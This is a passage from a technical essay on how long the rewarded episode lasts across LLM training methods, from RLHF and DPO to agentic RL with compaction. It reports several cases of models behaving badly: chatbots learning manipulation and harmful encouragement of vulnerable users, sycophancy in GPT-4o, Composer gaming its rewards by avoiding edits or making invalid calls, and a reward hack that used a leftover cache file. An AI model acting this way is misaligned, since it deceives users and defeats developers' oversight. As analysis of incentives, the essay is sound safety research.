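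Even within one attempt, the reward can favour outputs for reasons other than likelihood. A prediction may cover several tokens, but a correct one-token prediction receives the same reward as a correct five-token prediction. Since longer predictions are more likely to contain an error, the model has an incentive to keep its predictions short.

Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, and trained it on hard-to-predict tokens from competition mathematics. Before this training, its accuracy on the hardest tokens in their test set was 20.43 per cent when it predicted directly and 1.41 per cent when it reasoned first. Afterwards, its accuracy with reasoning was 23.75 per cent.

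Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a finer reward. The model writes a thought before it predicts the true token, and the reward is

$$r = \ln \frac{P_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{with}}$ is the probability the model assigns to the true token after reading the preceding text and the thought. $P_{\text{without}}$ is the probability a slowly updated copy of the model assigns to the same token after reading only the preceding text. In the sentence about rain, suppose the copy gives "roof" a probability of 0.05. If the model gives it 0.20 after a thought about storms and houses, the reward for that thought is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the model gives it 0.05 after another thought, the reward is 0. If the program samples only these two thoughts, their advantages are about +1.39 and −1.39, and the update makes the tokens of the useful thought more likely.

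The program calculates this reward separately at each position, using the true preceding text. A thought before "roof" can't be rewarded for helping predict the next sentence, so the span for its tokens ends once the program has scored "roof". The experiments applied the method to only one randomly chosen token per document.

Both methods are called pretraining and use ordinary text, but they are consequence-blind only between attempts. Within an attempt, the model's words become part of its own input. A reader of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* made the same point about o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning on its written reasoning.

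## Preference fine-tuning: a response, a conversation or a relationship with the user

In standard RLHF, a reward model scores each response as soon as it is complete. The incentivized episode ends there, so nothing the user writes next affects the score. Developers can extend the episode to later turns of a conversation, and some ways of using ratings may unintentionally extend it to later conversations.

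### From prompt to score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes this stage as a bandit problem, meaning reinforcement learning with one decision per episode. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a customer's prompt at random.
2. The model writes a response, sampling one token at a time.
3. The reward model gives the whole response one score, and the episode ends.
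4. The program subtracts a penalty at each token for drifting from the model that this stage started with. The penalty limits how far the model can go in exploiting the reward model's mistakes.
5. PPO updates the model.

One can also treat each token as an action and the response as the episode, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) does. The score then arrives at the last token. If the response $y$ to prompt $x$ has $T$ tokens and gets the score $R(x,y)$, the return for token $t$ with $\gamma = 1$ is

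$$G_t = R(x,y) - \beta \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $y_{<k}$ is the response so far, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Each token's return is the full score minus the penalties from that token to the end of the response. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and a response has 200 tokens, each twice as likely as under the starting model. The penalty for each token is then about 0.035, so the first token's return is the score minus 6.9, and the last token's is the score minus 0.035.

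The sum includes nothing after token $T$, and the next prompt is a new random draw that the response can't influence. The pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) has the same limit, because it fits the critic's estimate for each token to the rewards up to the end of that response. Some programs put the drift penalty into the loss instead of the reward, as in *VinePPO* (2024). Each token is then penalized only for its own drift, but the score still affects the update for every token.

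The people whose judgments trained the reward model may have imagined how a user would react to each response. As with MONA's approval, this would affect how far-sighted the rewarded behaviour is, but it wouldn't lengthen the episode.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and, in its basic form, without sampling. The developers store a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Training then lowers the loss

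$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so training pushes every token in the preferred response up, and every token in the rejected response down, with equal strength. At the start of training, that strength is $\beta/2$. A dull opening sentence can therefore be pushed up because the response ends well, as in RLHF.

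But the model only reads these responses. As in pretraining, the stored tokens are the same whatever the model would have written itself. If other people or models wrote the pairs, the span for its outputs is therefore empty. In online DPO, the current model writes both responses and a judge then compares them. The verdict is a consequence of the tokens the model sampled, so the span runs until the verdict. The span therefore depends on who wrote the pairs as well as on which algorithm the developers used.

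### One conversation under three arrangements

Developers also train chatbots on transcripts with several turns, but a transcript of this kind doesn't make the whole conversation one incentivized episode.

Suppose a user wants a speech for his sister's wedding. The model's first reply can ask what she is like or offer a generic speech. Its second reply is a draft and its third is the final version. A judge scores the final version 0.9 on average if the model began with the question and 0.5 if it didn't. If the model is equally likely to begin either way, the baseline for the first reply is 0.7.

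| Arrangement | Replies the current model writes | Replies training credits | Advantage of asking | Advantage of a generic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two replies are stored text | Third | Third | None | None |
| Model writes all three, program masks the first two | All | Third | None | None |
| Model writes all three, each gets the final score | All | All | +0.2 | −0.2 |

In the first arrangement, the program copies the earlier exchanges from a log into the prompt, and the model writes only the last reply.

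In the second, the model's question really does raise the final score, but masking removes the first two replies from the policy-gradient loss. No update makes the question more or less likely because of what it led to. Like yesterday's gift in the prisoner's dilemma, the question has no average effect on which third reply training favours. (The update can still change how the model processes the earlier text, because the third reply depends on that processing.)

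Only the third arrangement makes the conversation the incentivized episode for the opening reply.

A developer could also have a judge score each reply separately. If the question scores 0.3 and the generic speech scores 0.6, their advantages are −0.15 and +0.15, so training discourages the question. Each span is still only one reply long, even though the model writes all three replies and training credits them all.

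### Crediting later turns on purpose

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that a rater can't easily tell whether a chatbot should answer or ask for details without seeing how the conversation continues. They therefore had a judge compare two complete conversations that started from the same prompt. The value of giving reply $y_h$ at turn $h$, after the conversation $x_h$, is

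$$Q(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\, P(\text{final conversation wins}) - \alpha \sum_{h'=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}_{h'} \;\middle|\; x_h, y_h \right]$$

where $H$ is the last turn, $\mathrm{KL}_{h'}$ measures drift from the starting model at turn $h'$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for it. Every reply gets credit for the final result.

Shani and colleagues tested this with simulated lessons of about ten turns, in which one language model taught a topic to another. The teacher had to find out how the student preferred to learn, such as by discussion rather than lectures. For comparison, they trained teachers with single-turn RLHF, using a judge that compared two possible replies by their likely effect on the rest of the lesson.

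Gemini Ultra judged the finished lessons. Multi-turn RLHF beat this baseline 82 per cent of the time when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, but only 55 per cent of the time when it had 770 million. A method that learned directly from comparisons of whole conversations beat the baseline at least 93 per cent of the time with the larger teacher and 72 per cent with the smaller one. No people took part, so these figures reflect only Gemini's judgements of the lessons.

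Another baseline continued the lesson from each of the two replies and compared the endings. Multi-turn RLHF still beat this baseline 59 per cent of the time under a different judge. Shani and colleagues suggest that comparing endings becomes misleading as training changes the teacher, because the endings come from lessons taught under the old policy.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had the current model continue conversations with a simulated user during training. The reward for reply $m_j$ is

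$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\!\left[ R^*(\text{conversation so far} + \text{future turns} \mid g) \right]$$

where $g$ is the user's goal. $R^*$ rewards success at the task and an engaging conversation, and deducts points for length. To save computation, the program simulates at most $w$ future turns. At $w = 0$ it counts only the immediate reply. The researchers tried windows of one to three turns and found two a good compromise between performance and cost.

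Training started from Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The table shows results for the version trained with online DPO. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches a target text.

| Model | Document editing (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
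| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. One reply guessed the details and wrote the wrong code, while another asked the user for them. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. A measure of immediate task success gave both replies zero, because one was wrong and the other contained no solution. With two or three simulated turns included, the reply that asked for details scored much higher.

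Like the simulated purchases in RLHS, the simulated turns count towards the span. With $w = 2$, training credits an opening reply only for the next two turns, even if real conversations last much longer. The habits it learns can still help in later turns. In a study of 201 people who each wrote a document over at least eight turns, ratings for the original model fell in turns six to nine, while CollabLLM's kept rising. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time users took by 10.4 per cent.

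On a separate test of question answering, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But the training also made it less likely to answer clear questions directly, which it did in 72 per cent of cases, down from 90 per cent.

Asking questions can also be a way to avoid bad ratings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on live users' reactions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model learned to put off risky ones by asking questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Composer had benefited from asking questions even when the work never got done, whereas in CollabLLM's training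 a question earns reward if it leads to a better result.

Methods from 2026 divide the credit more finely, because a single final score can't show which turn helped:

- *EIBench* (2026) trains chatbots to respond to people's emotions. A simulated user's emotional state changes after each reply, and the change serves as the reward for that reply.
- *MICA* (2026) does similar work on emotional support. It combines the immediate reward for each reply with the total reward from that turn onwards.
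- *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) credits the user's next reaction only to what the model did just before it, but credits the final task reward to the whole run.

Training can assign credit more finely without shortening the span. If a reply's only reward is the user's next reaction, its span is one exchange. Adding a final task reward for the whole run extends the span to the end of the run, regardless of how much weight the next reaction carries.

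### Users whom the model has already influenced

Suppose a chatbot flatters a user on Monday, and on Friday the grateful user gives a thumbs-up to an ordinary answer. In response-level training, the thumbs-up makes Friday's answer more likely. Monday's flattery gets credit only if the program includes Friday's rating in Monday's return. If it doesn't, and the developers use a policy-gradient method, the effect of the user's gratitude averages out, as the effect of the gift does.

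Ratings given later in a conversation can affect whether training reinforces earlier replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they pooled the ratings within each conversation and selected the top and bottom sixteenth of conversations. They trained the model to make every reply in the top group more likely and every reply in the bottom group less likely.

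In one task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as gambling. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks in its first reply. The researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic, but it shows that training can reward a reply for a rating the user gave after acting on it.

In another task, users described personal problems and rated a single reply. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify those users and give it to them, while behaving well with the rest.

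Neither result required influence across conversations. In the main experiments, each conversation had only one or two replies to train and began with a new starting state. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. They describe the pooled score as a sum in one place and an average in another. A sum would also favour keeping the user talking, since every rating is positive.

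In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

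OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as rating responses to a prompt and making the better-rated ones more likely. Under that procedure, a rating given on Friday would not reinforce a reply given on Monday. But before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a few users and looks at their ratings and how they use it. If the same people use it for several days, its earlier replies can affect these results. In this case, OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The test could therefore select for effects across conversations, but only through the single decision of whether to launch the model.

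OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post about the same update, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction much more weight. If OpenAI waited a month and then rewarded each reply according to the user's satisfaction, the incentivized episode would grow to a month. If it used satisfaction after a month only to decide which immediate ratings to trust, the episode would stay short.

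### Memory between sessions

A memory feature gives an earlier conversation another way to affect a later rating. Suppose a chatbot stores a note after Monday's conversation that the user likes encouragement. Friday's prompt includes the note, and the user gives the chatbot's encouraging answer a thumbs-up. Training credits Friday's answer, given that note. It doesn't credit Monday's reply or the decision to store the note unless the training program includes them in the same return. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but saw no evidence that it does so broadly.

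Training data may contain memories that the model being trained did not write. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the users' stored profiles in advance. Because the profiles were fixed, the chatbot could learn to exploit one but not to create one for later use.

The system in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) learns from feedback which memories to retrieve for each user. It scores the user's next message by signs such as "thanks" or "incorrect", then adjusts a stored representation of the user towards or away from the memories it has just used. The adjustment can affect many later conversations, but it depends only on the next message, so the system evaluates each choice of memories over one exchange.

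### Reward models trained on users' reactions

The zero-average argument may fail when developers train a reward model on ratings from users whom their chatbots have already influenced. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a reward model, built at Meta to predict whether a user will mark a response with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1 per cent of messages. Each of the 1 million training examples had one response and up to ten earlier turns as context, so a heart counts only for the response that received it.

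Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That later activity influenced the choice of signal, but no response received direct credit for it.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on the predictions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests with at least 1 million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with a small weight on the new reward and by 28 per cent with a larger one. When the weight was too high, the chatbot learned to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

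If developers repeat this cycle, each new reward model learns from users whom earlier versions of the chatbot have influenced. Suppose a company deploys two versions to separate groups of users. The warm version gives warm replies 90 per cent of the time and plain replies otherwise, and the plain version does the reverse. Over several weeks, users of the warm version start giving hearts more often, but both groups slightly prefer plain replies. The rates below are invented.

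| Users of | Warm replies that get a heart | Plain replies that get a heart |
|---|---|---|
| Warm version | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Plain version | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Both, pooled | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Plain replies do better in each group, but warm replies do better in the pooled data because most of them went to generous users. A reward model that can't distinguish the groups will therefore score warm replies higher. Pooling rewards from different periods led Q-learning to favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in the same way.

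The reward model scores warm replies higher in general because earlier warm replies made users more generous with hearts, and this makes the chatbot more likely to give warm replies. This happens even though the reward model never links a particular reply on Monday with a heart on Friday. By the rule used for Q-learning, the incentivized episode then extends into later conversations.

This would matter most for developers who retrain often on live data. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports training on a fixed set of user conversations and predicts major gains from continually updating a deployed model. Jackson and colleagues already release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. They usually receive a programmer's feedback within an hour of an edit, but the same programmer may also rate many later checkpoints.

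Developers could reduce the problem by comparing each rating with that user's usual ratings. In the example, users of the warm version give hearts to 2.5 per cent of warm replies, slightly below their average of 2.55 per cent. If we subtract each group's average before pooling the data, warm replies score 0.09 percentage points below zero and plain replies 0.09 above. The reward model would then give plain replies higher scores, which matches the preference of both groups.

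## Agentic reinforcement learning: one task over many steps and context windows

In preference fine-tuning, the incentivized episode usually ends after a single reply. Agents usually get their grade at the end of a task, and that grade applies to every command the model issued along the way. The episode then lasts as long as the task, which can take hours.

### From a group of rollouts to an update

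Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes agentic reinforcement learning for a coding model. The reward depends on the final state of the codebase, including whether the code is correct. The training program runs several rollouts of the same task, each in an isolated container, and compares them.

A common way to compare them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If $G$ rollouts of one task earn the rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

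$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. GRPO doesn't need a critic, because the other attempts show how much reward to expect. Suppose one of four rollouts passes the tests. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
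| First | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If all four had passed or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the model nothing.

Cursor's team doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it can make trivial differences look important. Suppose all four rollouts pass, but a small length penalty leaves one with a reward of 0.98. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −1.73, the same size as the advantage for the only success in the table. Without the division, the advantage is −0.015.

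The program then applies each rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. Leaving out a limit on how far one batch can move the model, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{k} m_{i,k}\, \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid c_{i,k})$$

Here $y_{i,k}$ is token $k$ of rollout $i$, and $c_{i,k}$ is the text in the model's context at that point. The mask $m_{i,k}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from a tool, and $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in the whole group.

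Without the mask, a successful search would train the model to generate the text of the web page it had found. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter search agent averaged 36.07 per cent accuracy on seven sets of questions when trained with the mask and 34.53 per cent when trained without it. *Search-R1* (2025) reports more stable training with the mask.

A masked tool output still affects the reward, because the model reads the page and the page influences what it does next. The search query gets credit for that effect because the model wrote the query. In the wedding-speech example, by contrast, the program masked the model's own replies, so they got no credit for what followed.

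### From each action to the grade

Suppose an agent starts work at 9:00 and makes its last edit at 11:50, and the test suite finishes at 12:00. The incentivized episode is three hours long for the first command and ten minutes long for the last edit. A token count can be a poor measure of this length, because a 50-minute build lengthens the episode for earlier actions by 50 minutes but might add only a few dozen tokens.

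The update may come later still, since GRPO has to wait for the slowest rollout in the group. This wait doesn't lengthen the span if the rollouts are isolated, because nothing the first agent did can affect how the others turn out. Similarly, if the graders test a copy of the codebase saved at 11:50, the test results still count, but whatever happens to the original after 11:50 doesn't.

An episode also doesn't have to end when the model's parameters change. During Composer 2's training, the program could load new parameters in the middle of a rollout, and the final reward still applied to every token in the rollout. An early version of the model could therefore get credit for a task that a later version finished.

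Because the final grade applies to every step, it can also reinforce the early steps of a reward hack. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to reimplement a feature that the developers had deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature. If the tests then pass, the steps spent finding the cache get the same advantage as the steps spent writing the code. MONA's one-step updates would not pass that reward back to the earlier steps.

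### Rewards for single steps

A single grade gives little information about which of several hundred actions mattered. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured this problem in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, by looking at cases where an agent took the same action in the same state in several rollouts. At the peak, more than 40 per cent of these actions had a positive advantage in some rollouts and a negative one in others, depending on what happened later.

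Their method, BEACON, splits each rollout at milestones, such as picking up an object. An action at step $t$ that leads up to a milestone at step $t_k$ earns

$$r_t = R_{\text{ms}}\, \gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

where $R_{\text{ms}}$ is the reward for the milestone and $\gamma$ is 0.95. An action ten steps before the milestone thus earns about 60 per cent of it. The program compares this reward with the average in other rollouts that reached the same milestone, which gives a segment advantage. It then adds this to the usual advantage for the whole rollout:

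$$\hat A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{traj}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{seg}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments. The segment advantage depends only on events up to the milestone, but the first term depends on how the task ends, so the incentivized episode still runs to the end of the task. Without the first term, the episode would stop at the next milestone, and an agent would get no credit for picking up an object in a way that made the next stage easier.

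With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON completed 92.9 per cent of the longest ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.5 per cent for GRPO. These "long" tasks need more than seven steps at best, which is very short compared with a coding task, and the simulator makes milestones easy to detect. Opposite advantages for the same action aren't necessarily mistakes, because an action that leads to success half the time should sometimes get credit and sometimes blame, and the average comes out right over enough rollouts. BEACON reduces this noise and rewards partial progress, neither of which requires a shorter episode.

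As with chatbots, rewarding each step shortens the episode only if later rewards don't count towards earlier steps. GRPO normally counts them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when each step has a reward, a step's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a training signal for single turns. In a rollout with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. The final reward still covers the whole rollout.

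### Discounting and time limits

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the weights on present and later rewards, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the effective horizon. At $\gamma = 0.999$, it is 1,000 steps. The horizon is a rough guide rather than a cutoff, because a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its value and one 5,000 steps away for 0.7 per cent.

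The effect of discounting depends heavily on what counts as a step. Suppose a rollout has 200 tool calls, 200,000 tokens and a reward only at the end. If each call is a step, the first action gets 82 per cent of the reward at $\gamma = 0.999$. If each token is a step, the first token gets about $10^{-87}$ of the reward, so training would in practice ignore the final reward when updating that token. The GRPO update above has no discount, so the first token gets full credit.

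Time limits cap the span, since a rollout that has to stop after two hours can't earn any reward in the third. How the program handles rollouts that hit the limit also matters. Some developers leave them out of training, while Cursor keeps them in. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, one team found that leaving them out made outputs grow too quickly.

If training discards certain kinds of failed attempts, a model can learn to fail in those ways. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

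Developers can also encourage speed without changing where the episode ends. Composer 2's reward includes a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns. Each extra call adds more to the penalty on a short task than on a long one, so the model learns to finish easy tasks quickly but can still make hundreds of calls on hard ones.

### A test suite today or a sales figure next week

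The grade can come long after the agent stops. Suppose four one-hour rollouts each produce a new checkout page for an online shop. The developers can grade the pages immediately with a test suite, or show each page to a quarter of the shop's customers and measure the profit a week later. The numbers below are invented, and each advantage is the reward minus the group's mean.

| Checkout page | Test result | Advantage from tests | Profit after a week ($1,000s) | Advantage from profit |
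|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple page | 1 | +0.25 | 6 | +2 |
| Simple page that fails on older phones | 1 | +0.25 | 2 | −2 |
| Page that adds a paid warranty unless the customer objects | 1 | +0.25 | 8 | +4 |
| Page that doesn't load | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −4 |

If the reward comes from the test suite, the episode for the first action lasts about an hour, and the first three pages look equally good. If the reward comes from the profit figure, the episode lasts a week and an hour. Training then discourages the page that fails on older phones, but it also favours the unwanted warranty. If customers demand refunds in the third week, no update will reflect them.

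Waiting for the results is difficult. Each version needs real customers, who can't be reset between rollouts as a container can, and the developers have to run all four versions in the same week so that a holiday doesn't distort the comparison. The model also changes in the meantime. A team that releases a checkpoint every five hours, as Jackson and colleagues can, could release 33 more before a week's results came in. The rollouts would then come from an old checkpoint, which makes training harder.

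Even so, grading may come to depend on later events. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, and users to return every few hours or less often to judge a complete result. They are adapting their training to this slower feedback. In live tests, they also measure whether an agent's edits persist in the codebase. If a developer used persistence as the reward, the episode would run until the program checked whether the edits were still there.

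### When a task outgrows the context window

A long task can produce more text than fits in the model's context window. One solution is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. This divides the rollout into segments, each starting from the task and the latest summary.

Whether the episode continues from one segment into the next depends on how the program assigns credit. Suppose an agent finds the cause of a bug in the first segment. The agent fixes the bug 80 per cent of the time if its summary mentions the cause, and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If the two kinds of summary are equally likely, the average reward is 0.5.

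When both segments share the final reward, the advantage is +0.3 for mentioning the cause and −0.3 for omitting it. When the program trains only on the second segment, or grades each segment separately, the summary gets no credit for the fix it made possible. Training also doesn't improve the summaries if a separate, fixed model writes them.

In pretraining, a loss can't train computation in an earlier context window, because no gradient flows back across the boundary. A shared reward can train computation in every segment without such a gradient, because the program multiplies each segment's own gradient by the same advantage.

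*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called SUPO, which trains tool use and summaries together. In SUPO, the context $c_{i,k}$ from the earlier update contains the latest summary instead of the full history, and every token in every segment gets the same $\hat A_i$.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to read a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, the model rewrites a memory of 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers a question using only that memory. Each chunk is a separate conversation with its own context, but training applies the advantage computed from the final answer to all of them. A note about chunk 2 can therefore get credit for an answer given after chunk 12.

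In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) let the agent open a branch for part of a task and return with a short message. The program then removes the branch's other text from the context. They compared this method with using summaries and with keeping everything, using the same 36-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) and programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) solved before and after reinforcement learning.

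| Agent | Largest context | Research questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 32,000 tokens | 28.6 → 44.6 | 43.6 → 48.0 |
| Keeps everything | 327,000 tokens | 47.8 → 54.0 | 55.2 → 57.4 |
| Summarizes when full | 32,000 tokens, up to 10 times | 38.6 → 52.7 | 48.8 → 55.0 |
| Folds branches | 32,000 tokens, up to 10 times | 42.0 → 62.0 | 49.2 → 58.0 |

Training nearly closed the gap between the summarizing agent and the agent with ten times the context. Part of the folding agent's gain came from extra penalties. With the final reward alone, it reached 56.7 and 56.4 per cent.

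One of these step penalties almost eliminates the final result's effect on the tokens in a failed tool call. The program subtracts 1 from each token's reward and sets any negative total to 0. The final reward is either 0 or 1, so these tokens always get 0. Whether the task later succeeds can then affect their advantage only through the group's mean and standard deviation.

Cursor trains Composer to write its own summaries and applies the final reward to all the segments. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) compares these summaries with ones produced using a carefully written prompt. Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the prompted ones averaged more than 5,000, and compaction reduced performance by half as much. The comparison uses Cursor's own benchmark and doesn't separate the effect of sharing the reward across segments from other effects of training.

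A case in *AutoCompact* (2026) suggests that training on the final reward may improve a model's summaries beyond what it learns from examples. A model that had learned to summarize from examples wrote a summary that recorded a syntax error in its code but proposed finishing anyway, and the code failed with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary of the same task proposed checking the code first, and the code passed. This is one task, chosen as an illustration.

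### Dividing the credit between segments

Several methods keep the final reward but share it out unevenly. *FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) computes separate losses for summaries and other actions, because a summary changes everything the agent will see afterwards. In *ECHO* (2026), the agent chooses which earlier turns to carry into its next context, and those turns get credit if the task succeeds.

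*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model cite important turns in its summaries. A model could abuse this by citing every turn, so the program checks the citations against other rollouts of the same task. A turn, such as a search, gets extra credit if it is cited only in successful rollouts, and the normal amount if it is cited in both successful and failed ones. Turns cited only in failed rollouts can get extra blame.

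Self-Credit beat the strongest alternative on BrowseComp-Plus by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test had only 83 questions, so these leads are about seven and five questions. Self-Credit's weights only multiply an advantage that still depends on the final answer, so the method doesn't shorten the episode.

### Working for longer than the training episode

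A model can often handle longer tasks than those it was trained on. Yu and colleagues trained MemAgent on documents of about 60,000 tokens, which it read in 12 chunks, rewriting its memory after each one. The 14-billion-parameter version answered 84 per cent of questions correctly on documents of 56,000 tokens, and still answered 71 per cent correctly on documents of 3.5 million tokens, or about 700 chunks. Training with 12 rewrites was apparently enough for the model to keep important facts through hundreds of them.

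Lu and colleagues also found that their agent did better on hard searches when they allowed it more rounds of summaries than it had in training. *Reasoning Cache* reports a method that lets models reason for about ten times as long as they did in training. So an agent that works for a day wasn't necessarily trained on day-long episodes.

### What developers have published

Developers have released some figures on how long their agents work, but not all of them describe training.

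| Developer | Published figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (Composer 2) | Hundreds of tool calls on long tasks, with several segments sharing one reward | Training |
| Cursor (Composer 2.5) | Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | Training |
| MiniMax | From seconds to hours | Training |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | Millions of tokens, and more than 24 hours on one task | Use and internal tests |

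The figure for the Chinese AI company MiniMax comes from *Forge*, the company's description of its training system. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls the model its first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. The 24-hour figure comes from internal tests, and The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of the tasks. That figure may reflect extrapolation like MemAgent's.

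Cursor's account is the most useful for finding the incentivized episode because it gives both the rule for credit and the length of the rollouts. The episode for the first action in a chain of segments lasts until the final grade. But Cursor gives the rollout length in tokens and tool calls, which can't be converted into hours without knowing how long the tools took.

No major developer appears to have published the longest time between an action and its grade in training. Developers also generally don't publish their time limits and discount factors, or whether any of their graders wait for events outside the training environment. Knowing the typical time between an action and its grade wouldn't be enough to decide whether a goal is beyond-episode by the cautious standard, which depends on the longest such time for any action.

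## Chained tasks and state that persists between rollouts

The final grade usually ends the incentivized episode for an agent's task, but the agent's work may go on to affect other rollouts. It might leave a useful script in a shared repository, fill up a disk or save a note that another rollout later finds. Anything that one rollout can change and another can encounter is persistent state. Whether persistent state makes the incentivized episode longer depends on two things:

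- **Contact:** whether events in one rollout can change another rollout's reward.
- **Credit:** whether training counts that reward towards the actions in the first rollout.

### Contact without credit, and credit without contact

Suppose an agent can take time during a coding task to write a reusable script. This lowers its reward for the task by 0.1 but raises the next rollout's reward by 0.3 if that rollout can find the script. The table shows how writing the script changes the average reward that training credits to the first task's actions, assuming the program compares each rollout only with others that the script can't affect.

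| Arrangement | Contact | Credit | Effect of writing the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sandboxes, separate rewards | No | No | −0.1 |
| Shared repository, separate rewards | Yes | No | −0.1 |
| Shared repository, both tasks get the sum of the rewards | Yes | Yes | +0.2 |
| Clean sandboxes, both tasks get the sum of the rewards | No | Yes | −0.1 |

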